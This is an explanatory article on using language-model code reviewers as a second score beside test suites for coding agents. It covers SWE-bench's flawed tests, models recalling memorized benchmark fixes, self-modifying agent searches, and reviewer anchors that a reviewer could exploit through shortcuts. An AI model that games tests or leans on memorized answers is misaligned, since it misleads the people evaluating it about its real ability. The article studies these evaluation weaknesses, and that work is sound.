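# Agent-as-a-judge code review as a second score for coding agents

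## Coding agents, test suites and the case for a second score

Agent-as-a-judge code review is a method of scoring AI systems that write software. A language model reads each code change a system proposes and accepts or rejects it, roughly as a project's maintainer would. The share of changes it accepts is a second score, used alongside the usual one, the share that pass automated tests. Researchers use both scores to compare systems and, more recently, to guide automated searches for better ones. Because the reviewing model makes mistakes too, researchers also test it on changes already labeled "accept" or "reject".

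### A bug fix and its tests

A coding agent, or coder, is a language model with tools (a file editor, a command line) and a program that gives the model its instructions and runs its commands. It receives a task and a code repository, the folder that holds a project's source files, and edits those files to complete the task. Its proposed changes are called a patch, which people read as a diff, a list of the lines removed and added. In an open-source project, a contributor submits a patch as a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge it into the main version of the code or reject it.

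A bug in Django, a Python framework for websites, made it accept usernames that ended with a line break. Django checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` matches either at the very end of a text or just before a final line break. The developers replaced it with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Two validators used the pattern, so the patch changes two lines.

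A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. A test for this bug gives the validator a name ending in a line break and checks that the validator rejects it. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

The username bug is one of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task pairs a real bug report from one of twelve open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it. Each task also has tests, some of which fail before the fix and pass after it, while the rest pass both times and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent sees the bug report and the code but not the tests, and its patch counts as a success only if every test passes. OpenAI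 built the Verified set in 2024 by having three engineers screen each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and keeping 500 of them.

Anyone who wants a program to choose among many versions of an agent needs a single number for it to raise. That number is the utility. In the simplest case it is the success rate over *n* tasks,

$$U(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if agent *a*'s patch for task *i* passes all the tests and 0 if it does not. An agent that succeeds on three tasks of four has a utility of 0.75. Whatever mistakes the tests make go straight into *U*.

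### How tests err

Suppose a coder leaves the username pattern alone and pastes a block into both validators to reject any name ending in a line break. This works, and the tests pass. A maintainer would probably still send it back and ask for the `\Z` instead.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates how common such cases are. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, one from pytest) and showed them 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

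Maintainers' judgments are also inconsistent. METR gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged, and they would have merged only 68 percent. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 percent into 50 percent. The maintainers' scores were on average 35 percentage points below the test scores before this correction and 24 points below after it (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

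Maintainers rejected some patches over style or project conventions, and others for the more serious reason that they broke other code or did not solve the reported problem at all. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise and resubmit, so METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Newer models may also do better. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made their standard more lenient than usual.

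Tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI took the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. In 59.4 percent of them, the engineers found faults in the tests or the task description serious enough to make success extremely difficult or impossible. The most common fault, in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was a test that requires one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task on pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name crashes on import. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that the task description did not ask for. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate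 bugs in one function. The benchmark's task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited because models kept failing them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. METR also looked for wrongful failures and found them in only one of 27 issues. The two findings don't contradict each other, because METR asked whether a particular failed patch deserved to pass, while OpenAI asked whether the tests could fail a correct patch. METR's sample is also so small that the true rate could be as high as 19 percent.

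Models can also memorize public benchmark problems, which makes overly specific tests a bigger problem. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task text, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release history. An equally skilled model that hadn't memorized this detail would fail those tests.

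OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the research institute Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but it turned out to have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes them to the use of tests from pull requests. Developers write these tests to check one specific change, so they are a poor general standard for judging other solutions.

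### Judges that read and judges that check

A maintainer who read every patch could correct both errors, but there are too few maintainers to read the thousands of patches that a search for better agents produces. Researchers therefore use a language model to read them. In the basic version, LLM-as-a-judge, the model receives a fixed text and returns a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where *x* is the thing to judge, *C* is the context supplied and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. For the username bug, *x* would be the two changed lines and *C* the bug report, perhaps with a list of criteria. The judge would have no way to find out whether another file contained a third copy of the faulty pattern.

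An agent-as-a-judge can gather evidence before it decides. It might search the repository for other uses of the pattern, or run the new validator on a name with a line break at the end. You and colleagues define it as a judge that at each step chooses an action, receives a result and updates its record of the case, then bases its verdict on the final record. At least one action has to obtain evidence, verify a specific point or reconsider a judgment in the light of another check, and its result has to influence what follows. A fixed routine of checks qualifies, but five copies of a model that each give an overall score and then vote do not, even if their prompts assign them different roles. An earlier version of the survey described agentic judges more by their capabilities (planning, tools, memory, several models in collaboration). The newer definition is easier to apply to a particular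 reviewer because it depends on what the reviewer checks and how the result is used. You and colleagues also compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, so extra checking does not guarantee better verdicts.

The name comes from *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now old. The paper introduced DevAI, a set of 55 tasks that each ask for a small AI application and are divided into requirements, 365 in all. Three open-source developer agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o, with a half-hour limit. Three human experts then judged whether each agent had met each requirement. Working separately, they spent about 58 hours on this, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 percent of the requirements. They then debated for another 28.5 hours to reach a consensus, which the paper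 used as its reference. The table gives the percentage of requirements on which each judge matched that consensus. Some judges also saw a log of the developer agent's steps.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-judge, no log | 84.2 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| Agent-as-a-judge, no log | 88.5 | 83.9 | 90.4 |
| LLM-as-a-judge, with log | 68.9 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Agent-as-a-judge, with log | 92.1 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
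| Average single expert | 89.3 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 95.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| Always answering "not met" | 77.9 | 55.2 | 57.1 |

The last row, calculated from the experts' count of how many requirements each agent had met, is a baseline for the others. It shows how a judge would score by giving the same answer every time. MetaGPT met so few requirements that a judge could score 78 percent by marking all of them unmet. The plain language model scored less than that when it had the log, and on OpenHands without the log it beat the constant answer by only three points. The agentic judge did much better than the constant answer on all three agents. With the log, it also matched the experts' consensus more often than the average single expert did, even though the experts had an advantage because the consensus was based on their own answers. It never matched the consensus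 as often as the experts' majority vote did.

Zhuge and colleagues then tested which components of their judge mattered, using OpenHands as the test case. A judge that could only answer questions about the supplied material agreed with the consensus 65 percent of the time. Adding a map of the project's files raised agreement to 76 percent, the ability to read those files raised it to 82, and a component that finds the files relevant to each requirement raised it to 90. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one wrong verdict led to others. The agentic judge cost about 31 dollars, close to the plain judge's 30, but took two hours instead of eleven minutes. The experts had taken 86.5 hours in total.

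Agreement near 90 percent is good for that task, but it does not carry over to code review. Whether a patch belongs in a project is a much broader question than whether a program saved its images in the right folder, and even qualified people differ widely on it, as METR's maintainers did.

### Coding agents that edit themselves

The quality of a score matters more when a program acts on it without a person in between. A self-improving coding agent patches its own controlling program, the patched copy attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and higher-scoring versions become the starting point for further patches. The underlying language model stays the same. The idea comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with benchmark results. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and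 colleagues, 2025) changed the rule for choosing which version to build on, so that it also counts the results of a version's descendants. Both systems started from an agent that solved 24 of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After 800 task attempts, the Darwin machine's best agent solved 32 and the Huxley machine's solved 34, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the new rule is better. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley machine raised the success rate from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the same agent scored 40.1 percent and its ancestor 34.8, so a good part of the gain was general skill, though some of it may have been adaptation to the original benchmark.

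Under such a procedure, flaws in the tests influence which agents are selected. An agent that pastes clumsy special cases into two validators scores the same as one that changes `$` to `\Z`. An agent that happens to guess the function names in the hidden tests outscores a better programmer that does not. Once every surviving version passes nearly all the tasks, the scores can no longer distinguish between them.

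### A cheap stand-in or an added criterion

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of search with learned evaluators, including a code reviewer that changes along with the coder during the search. They say such an evaluator can supply a score where no benchmark exists, act as a proxy that takes fewer resources to run than a benchmark, or add criteria that a benchmark cannot capture. Coding already has benchmarks, so only the last two uses apply, and they require different behaviour from the reviewer.

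Three patches for the username bug show the difference between a reviewer that stands in for the tests and one that adds a maintainer's criterion. The first patch uses `\Z` and passes the tests. The second pastes in the special cases and also passes. The third is clean and correct but fails because the test file imports a helper function under a name the patch's author could not have known. A reviewer that stands in for the tests should accept the first two and reject the third, since its job is to predict the test result at lower cost. A reviewer that adds a maintainer's criterion should accept the `\Z` patch and the clean fix, and reject the special cases. This second reviewer adds value only when it disagrees with the tests, which would always be a mistake for the first.

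To check whether a reviewer can stand in for tests, one can compare its verdicts with test results. Checking whether it adds a useful second criterion requires maintainers' decisions or some other judgment of quality, especially on patches that passed the tests, because test results can't distinguish between those patches. A reviewer that predicts test results perfectly may still add nothing about maintainability.

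Iacob and colleagues claim both uses for their code reviewer, which they call a cheaper and complementary surrogate. In a blog post, they describe it as a cheap second opinion that catches the maintainability problems tests miss. One reviewer may well do both to some extent, but each claim needs its own evidence. They base the claim about cost on comparing a single query to the reviewer with the coder's long sequence of edits and tool calls. But much of that sequence goes into writing the patch, which the reviewer also needs, so the saving is largest when the patch already exists.

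Iacob and colleagues call their reviewer an agent-as-a-judge, but it reads a diff and answers in a single query, which makes it an LLM-as-a-judge under the definition of You and colleagues. It becomes agentic only if the search, which may rewrite the reviewer's code, gives it something to check.

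## How a language-model reviewer scores a patch

A review can be as short as one question to a language model, or as long as a session in which the model reads source files and applies the patch to a copy of the project. Either way, a program assembles the material, sends it to the model with instructions, and turns the answer into a score.

### Inputs and outputs

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, reviewed 42 studies of language-model judges in software engineering. Only five of them judged patches, while 27 judged newly generated code. They write the general case as

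$$E(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{R}) \rightarrow (\mathcal{Y}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}).$$

On the left, $\mathcal{T}$ is the type of evaluation (judging one item, comparing two, or ranking a longer list), $\mathcal{C}$ is the criteria, $\mathcal{X}$ is the item or items, and $\mathcal{R}$ is an optional reference, such as a known correct solution. On the right, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the result, $\mathcal{E}$ is an optional explanation, and $\mathcal{F}$ is optional suggestions for improvement. For the username bug, $\mathcal{R}$ would be the developers' own `\Z` fix, if the reviewer can see it.

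The reviewer may return an accept-or-reject verdict, a grade or a preference between two patches. Verdicts are the easiest to use in a search for better coding agents, because they can be averaged like test results. A threshold turns a grade into a verdict. A preference is harder to use, because the better of two patches may still be unacceptable.

In the experiments of Iacob and colleagues on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, the reviewer reads the task statement and the diff, but never the hidden tests or the reference solution. A reviewer that had the tests could work out whether the patch passes them, and its verdict would no longer be separate from the test result. A reference solution can lead a reviewer to reject correct patches that solve the problem differently, and a new task doesn't have one. Giving the reviewer either would also risk leaks, because the coder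 and the reviewer are in the same set of files and the search can edit both.

### A single call

The search on DeepSWE starts with the cheapest design, a reviewer that makes one call to the model. Its instruction treats the task statement as the only specification. For every behavior that the statement requests, the reviewer has to locate the responsible code in the diff and check that it works. It should accept if the diff solves the stated problem, and reject if some requested behavior has no code behind it or has code that the reviewer can show to be wrong. It replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with its reasoning first and its decision second. A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes first can influence the decision, while reasoning that comes afterwards can only justify it. (This matters less for models that already reason before they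 answer.)

Meta uses a one-call judge to filter patches. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that fixes test failures in Meta's code. Some of its patches pass the test in ways engineers dislike, such as by relying on an outdated library. So once a patch passes, a small model based on Llama reads it along with ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones. The model returns a reason and a classification. Meta discards the patches classified as unacceptable and sends the rest through an automatic build-and-test system, then to a human engineer.

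To test the judge, engineers labeled 244 of the agent's patches, 57 as acceptable and 187 as unacceptable. The judge correctly rejected 72 and wrongly rejected 11, so 87 percent of its rejections were right. (The paper's table swaps the figures for the two classes, as the counts in its text show.) The 87 percent is only about 10 points higher than rejecting patches at random would achieve, since 77 percent of the patches were unacceptable.

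The judge also accepted 115 of the 187 bad patches. Of the 161 patches it accepted, 29 percent were acceptable, compared with 23 percent before filtering. That may be enough for a first filter if a human reviewer will catch the remaining bad patches. In a search for better coding agents, nobody would review the accepted patches, so more than 60 percent of the bad ones would count as successes.

### Rules that a search wrote

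Better instructions can improve a one-call reviewer without adding calls. Iacob and colleagues also ran their search on Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 smaller programming tasks. The first reviewer there gave a pass or fail on general code quality. A language-model agent then repeatedly rewrote the instructions, and the search promoted the versions that did best on a set of labeled pull requests. Three of the promoted versions served as the reviewer, one after another.

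The first takes the role of "a pragmatic senior maintainer". It passes a patch that plausibly delivers the intended behavior, stays localized and has no clear defect in correctness, compilation, security or data handling. It fails a patch only for a concrete blocker, such as obviously wrong behavior, API misuse, missing essential cases or meaningless tests. The rules end with a tie-breaker: "If evidence is balanced, prefer pass."

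The second keeps these rules and adds a sequence of steps. The reviewer infers the behavior that users should see, checks whether the production code implements it, looks for definite regressions or syntax and type errors, and only then considers style, test coverage and maintainability. Even then, "Style concerns without a concrete correctness risk should not cause fail."

The third is based on an earlier version than the second and lacks the second's additions, but it tightens the blocker rule. The reviewer must not invent a blocker from missing project context, because "the diff alone must show the defect". Broad but coherent mechanical migrations, build pipeline updates and consistent test-only fixes pass. A file that looks like it holds passwords or keys fails only if it exposes an actual secret or a dangerous permission.

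Under all three, a patch passes unless the reviewer can justify rejecting it. That makes sense for a reviewer that sees only a diff, because many apparent problems, such as a call to a function the diff doesn't define, disappear once the rest of the project is visible. But seeing only the diff also means the reviewer can't notice when a patch fails to change a file it should have changed. Another version in the same search added a warning against blindly passing bad patches. It became an ancestor of one of the two best coders, but it never served as the reviewer.

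Some of the third reviewer's rules also cover build pipelines and stored credentials, which Polyglot's small tasks hardly need. These rules fit the pull requests used to grade reviewers during the search, so the reviewer seems to have been developed on a different kind of patch from the ones it judges on Polyglot.

### A rubric for each bug

General rules don't specify what a correct fix for a particular bug has to do. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google wrote a separate rubric for each bug. In a small initial study, three of the researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs. When each used their own rubric, their agreement was only 0.31 on a kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two of them used the same rubric, their agreement was between 0.53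 and 0.84. Three newcomers who shared an improved set of rubrics reached 0.66.

Google's sanitizers found the bugs. These tools detect errors, such as the use of uninitialized memory, while a program runs. For each bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from the bug report and the known fix. The rubric contains the root cause, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. One engineer edits the draft and a second checks the edits. In one example, a program reads a variable it never set. The rubric requires the patch to initialize the variable where it is declared, using the value that means "unset", and to make the change in the source file instead of working around the problem in the test. Requiring initialization at the declaration is partly a matter of style, because setting the same value in every constructor would also stop the error.

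Engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary requirements, such as a general requirement that changes be minimal. In 10 they removed or loosened requirements that only the known fix would meet, and in 9 they corrected factual errors.

The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the bug report, the diff and the edited rubric. It writes out its thinking, labels the patch valid or invalid and gives a short justification. The researchers tested it on 115 patches for 48 bugs. Every patch had passed the test that originally failed. Three people judged each patch with the same rubric and settled disagreements by discussion, labeling 44 valid and 71 invalid. The published rates imply that the judge accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches and rejected 49 of the 71 invalid ones.

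It therefore disagreed with the human consensus on 25 patches. In ten cases it had overlooked a requirement in the rubric. Nine disagreements concerned changes that went beyond the bug, and six came from an ambiguous rubric. The human raters had disagreed with one another for much the same reasons, most often because one of them had overlooked a requirement.

The judge matched the three people on 71 of the 81 patches on which they agreed from the start. People would most want help with patches like the other 34, which the three had to discuss, but on those the judge matched their eventual consensus only 19 times. Rejecting all 34 would have matched the consensus 25 times.

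Shi and colleagues also gave the judge other material in place of the edited rubric:

| Material | Valid patches accepted | Accepted patches that were valid | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 93% | 65% | 0.57 |
| Unedited draft | 66% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Unedited draft, written without the template | 82% | 51% | 0.29 |
| Known fix, no rubric | 84% | 56% | 0.39 |

Human editing of the rubrics seems to make a large difference, and each bug's rubric needs editing only once, however many patches are scored. But the people who set the reference labels also used the edited rubrics, so part of the advantage in the first row may come from the judge and those people following the same rubric.

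### Comparing a patch with the known answer

Giving the judge the developer's own solution can make it very strict. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, used such a judge on merge conflicts, which arise when two developers change the same lines separately and someone has to combine their work. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the conflict, the proposed resolution and the resolution the developer committed. It accepts the proposal if the two resolutions are equivalent in meaning, even if the text differs.

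Instead of asking for a plain yes or no, Shen's method has the model write out evaluation steps and then weights each possible grade by the probability that the model assigns to it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s} p(s)\, s.$$

If the only grades were 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the score would be 0.7. Shen accepts a resolution when the score reaches 0.5. Raising the threshold would produce fewer false accepts and more false rejects.

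Before using the judge, Shen tested it on 292 human-labeled resolutions produced by conventional merge tools. It accepted 117 of the 181 good ones and none of the 111 bad ones, for a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 64.6 percent. Shen concludes that any acceptance rate measured with this judge is a lower bound on the true rate.

That conclusion depends on the judge being equally strict with other kinds of resolution. Shen also ran the judge on 132 resolutions written by language models, along with a conventional program that checks whether Java code parses and whether it declares anything twice. Five of the resolutions failed this check, and the judge had accepted four of them, despite its perfect record on the output of merge tools.

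Shen also tried a judge that did not see the developer's resolution. On 20 conflicts in which the two sets of changes were actually compatible, it accepted 15 of the 16 good resolutions and 2 of the 4 bad ones. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that seeing the developer's resolution made the main judge so strict.

These are the results of the three judges side by side:

| Judge | Material besides the proposed code | Good ones accepted | Bad ones rejected |
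|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's patch filter | Twenty labeled examples | 46 of 57 (81%) | 72 of 187 (39%) |
| Google's rubric judge | Bug report, edited rubric | 41 of 44 (93%) | 49 of 71 (69%) |
| Merge-conflict judge | Conflict, developer's resolution | 117 of 181 (65%) | 111 of 111 (100%) |

The judges used different models on different tasks, so we can't use the table to rank the designs. Still, the two judges that were given the known answer, or a rubric based on it, rejected a much larger share of the bad code. A reviewer without that answer needs other evidence, and the obvious source is the repository.

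### Looking beyond the diff

The DeepSWE reviewer's program receives the location of the complete repository as it was before the patch. The starting reviewer does not use it, but the search may rewrite the reviewer to read files, use tools or call the model several times. The first replacement still made a single call. Later ones read the repository, so they are agentic judges under the definition of You and colleagues if what they find influences the verdict.

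The second replacement writes an acceptance checklist from the task statement alone, before it sees the patch. It then inspects the source code in up to three rounds. Writing the checklist first is sensible because someone who has already read a patch tends to check what it does and can easily miss what it leaves out. The checklist resembles the rubrics of Shi and colleagues, but no engineer edits it and the model writes it without seeing the correct fix. Most of Shi and colleagues' drafts needed changes even though the model had seen the fix, which suggests some caution about unedited checklists.

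Another version splits the review into two model calls. In the first, the reviewer reads the task and the diff and requests up to eight readings from the repository. In the second, it decides whether to reject the patch. For every rejection it proposes, it must give a specific failing call to the patched code, with the expected result, the actual result and the part of the code responsible.

The model reads the files as they were before the patch, so it has to work out what they would look like afterwards. Its instructions therefore also state that code the patch removes is not a defect in the result, and that a file missing from the extracts doesn't mean the implementation is missing. A descendant of this version stopped showing the second call the first one's unverified suspicions. That may keep one mistake from leading to another, which happened when Zhuge and colleagues gave their judge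 a memory of its earlier verdicts. The two-call reviewer is an ancestor of the best coder on DeepSWE, but its own verdicts never counted in the search.

If a reviewer identifies a specific call it expects to fail but nobody runs it, the failure is only a prediction. For example, Shi and colleagues' judge cited compilation errors in five patches that had passed their tests.

The last reviewer in the DeepSWE search, which also scored best on the labeled patches, uses Git to apply the patch to a scratch copy of the repository. It can then read the files as they would be after a merge, and Git reports an error if the patch can't be applied. Applying the patch doesn't run the code, though. Compiling the scratch copy would catch code that doesn't parse, such as some of the resolutions that Shen's judge accepted, and running the suspect call would show whether it fails. It's also unclear how much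 of this reviewer's advantage comes from the scratch copy, because its instructions and code may differ from those of earlier reviewers in other ways.

### The username bug under lenient and strict rules

More evidence and stricter rules change different verdicts, as four patches for the username bug show. Three appeared earlier: one puts `\Z` in both validators, one pastes special cases into both, and one is a clean fix that fails only because of the name of a helper in the test file. The fourth puts `\Z` in only one validator. Suppose the bug report describes the problem without mentioning that there are two validators, and the hidden tests try both.

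The lenient reviewer follows the first set of Polyglot rules. The strict reviewer's rubric requires that both validators reject names that end in a line break, that every properly valid name stay valid, and that the patch correct the pattern itself instead of adding a check around it. The table gives the verdicts that follow from the rules, but a real model might not always reach them.

| Patch | Hidden tests | Lenient, diff only | Lenient, with repository | Strict, diff only |
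|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\Z` in both validators | pass | accept | accept | accept |
| Special cases in both validators | pass | accept | accept | reject |
| Clean fix, unknown helper name | fail | accept | accept | accept |
| `\Z` in one validator | fail | accept | reject | reject |

The half-finished patch looks fine as a diff. A reviewer that searches the repository for the old pattern finds the second validator and can point to a failing input, `"alice\n"`, which the validator accepts when it should raise an error. The strict reviewer catches the same mistake without opening the repository, but only because whoever wrote the rubric already knew about both validators.

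Reading the repository makes no difference for the pasted special cases. They work, so a reviewer that needs a concrete blocker has no reason to reject them. This casts some doubt on the claim by Iacob and colleagues that their reviewer catches maintainability problems that tests miss. The rules their search produced on Polyglot leave the reviewer little room to reject a patch for being hard to maintain, and the starting instruction on DeepSWE is about whether the code does what the task requires.

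Stricter rules can also cause errors by making the reviewer reject correct patches. Suppose the third requirement said the patch must replace `$` with `\Z`. The reviewer would then reject a patch that changes `$` to `$(?!\n)`, which tells Python to match only where no line break follows and fixes the bug just as well. Shi and colleagues' engineers had to correct requirements that fitted the known solution too closely in ten of their 50 drafts.

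## Accepted and rejected patches as the reference

Checking whether a new rule makes a reviewer better or only stricter requires comparing the reviewer's verdicts with known answers. These answers come from a fixed set of patches called the anchor. Each patch is labeled "accept" or "reject", and the reviewer's score is based on how often its verdicts match the labels. A search that keeps the highest-scoring reviewers will therefore favor those that agree with the labels, whether the labels came from careful judgment, a test suite or a maintainer's lack of time.

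Iacob and colleagues use a different anchor in each of their two coding searches, and split each anchor into training, validation and test parts. The model that rewrites the agents has access to results from the training part. Results on the validation part determine which reviewer the search promotes. The test part is held out until the search ends.

### Pull requests with human verdicts

The anchor in the Polyglot search comes from CRAVE (Code Review Agent Verdict Evaluation), a dataset of accepted and rejected pull requests. Li Zhang published it in 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Iacob and colleagues cite it as a dataset "from curated human code reviews", but they don't say who the reviewers were, what the curators removed, or how a review became a verdict.

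CRAVE has separate training, validation and test partitions. Iacob and colleagues drew 100 pull requests from each, 50 accepted and 50 rejected, so no pull request appears in more than one partition. With this even split, a reviewer that accepts everything scores only 50 percent.

A pull request often collects several reviews, so the rule for combining them into one verdict matters. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers on 3,109 pull requests, gave each pull request the status of its most definitive review and ranked approval highest. If one person requests changes and another approves, the pull request counts as approved. That may be fine for studying outcomes, but using the verdict as a reference for scoring an agent judge could penalize the judge for finding the problem that led to the request for changes.

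### Model-written patches with test results

The labels in the DeepSWE anchor come from tests, as Iacob and colleagues explain in an appendix to their paper. In the main text, though, they describe the anchor as a balanced set of publicly available accepted and rejected patches, which makes it sound like CRAVE. DeepSWE's public record contains various models' attempts at its 113 tasks. For each task, Iacob and colleagues took one patch that had passed the hidden tests and labeled it "accept", and one that had failed and labeled it "reject". Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all of these patches.

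The rejected patches were chosen to be hard to spot. For each task, the rejected patch is the most nearly correct failed attempt at the highest reasoning effort (the setting that controls how much a model thinks) where any attempt failed. For 80 of the tasks, this was the maximum effort. The rejected patches pass 91 percent of their tests on average, so a reviewer can't do well just by rejecting patches that are empty or obviously broken.

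The resulting 226 patches are split into 56 for training, 114 for validation and 56 for the final test. All tasks from one repository go into the same part, so the final test uses only codebases that were not used in the search. *SWE Review Traj*, another public dataset, appears to grade reviewers in a similar way. In one of its rows, a model approves another model's patch, and the approval counts as correct when the patch resolved the issue.

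The two patches in a pair may come from different models or effort settings, and they may differ in length and style. Iacob and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say that each pair "differs in correctness alone" because models wrote both patches. If one of the three models passes more often than the others, a reviewer could score a few points higher by recognizing that model's coding style.

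Choosing nearly correct patches also increases the risk of wrong labels. Suppose ten attempts at a task fail. Nine have real bugs, and the tenth is correct but fails one test that expects a particular function name. The tenth will probably pass the most tests, so it becomes the anchor's example of a bad patch.

How often this happens depends on DeepSWE's tests. The benchmark's creators call its tasks original, so the tests may be less tied to one solution than the pull-request tests that OpenAI criticized. Still, Iacob and colleagues don't mention checking any of the rejected patches by hand.

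### What each kind of label rewards

The four patches for the username bug and a fifth show how the two kinds of label differ. The fifth is identical to the first, but its author submits it after the project has merged someone else's fix. The last column assumes a careful maintainer who dislikes the pasted special cases.

| Patch | Label from tests | Label from the maintainer's decision |
|---|---|---|
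| `\Z` in both validators | accept | accept |
| Special cases in both validators | accept | reject |
| Clean fix, unknown helper name | reject | accept |
| `\Z` in one validator | reject | reject |
| `\Z` in both validators, submitted too late | accept | reject |

An anchor with test labels suits a reviewer that stands in for the tests, but any objection to the special cases then counts as a mistake. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but confines them to its own decision boundary. On DeepSWE, a reviewer with a perfect score would only reproduce the test results.

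CRAVE is therefore the only one of the two anchors from which a reviewer could learn a maintainer's criterion. But human decisions can differ for the same code, as the last row shows. The first and fifth patches contain the same code and have opposite labels, so a reviewer that sees only the code can't get both right.

### Why projects close pull requests

Such rejections are common. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests that coding agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. They removed the 1,249 without human comments, then inspected a sample of 717, 364 merged and 353 rejected. Two people independently classified each one, with very high agreement.

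Only 126 of the 353 rejections (35.7 percent) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2 percent) had workflow reasons, such as the pull request being a duplicate or going inactive. The other 117 (33.1 percent) had no visible reason. Some maintainers probably noticed a fault and closed the pull request without mentioning it, so the share of agent failures may be higher than 35.7 percent. Agent failures made up 53 percent of the 236 rejections with a known reason.

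*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) compared 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from human contributors. It found no stated reason for 67.9 percent of the rejections. The rate was 62.4 percent for humans and 69.0 percent for agents, so the lack of explanation is mostly not a reaction to AI. The most common stated reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests were that the project had chosen another solution (9.2 percent) and that the pull request had gone inactive (7.5 percent). Devin, one of the agents, automatically closes its own inactive pull requests, and inactivity accounted for 32 percent of its rejections. One person had opened a pull request as "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this."

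Only 1.1 percent of the rejections of agents' pull requests in this sample cited a bug or a broken interface. The gap between this figure and 35.7 percent may be due to method, since Peralta and colleagues counted failing automated checks as evidence of an agent's failure, while Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the discussion. The studies aren't independent, because both draw on AIDev, a large collection of pull requests that coding agents opened in 2025. Agents have improved since then, which may have changed the share of rejections due to bad code, but better code wouldn't prevent duplicates or abandoned experiments.

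These rejections limit how well an honest reviewer can score. Suppose that every accepted patch is sound and that a share *q* of the rejected ones have a fault in the code. A reviewer that identifies every fault and rejects nothing else gets all the accepted patches right, but only a share *q* of the rejected ones. On a balanced anchor, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1+q}{2}.$$

The accuracy limit is 68 percent using the 35.7 percent figure from Peralta and colleagues, and 77 percent using the 53 percent figure. A reviewer could score higher only by luck or by using some feature that correlates with rejection but doesn't make the code worse. CRAVE's curators may have removed rejections that had nothing to do with the code, in which case the limit would be higher. Unless we know what they removed, we can't tell whether a reviewer with 80 percent accuracy on CRAVE is good at finding faults or has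 learned a shortcut.

### What a merge establishes

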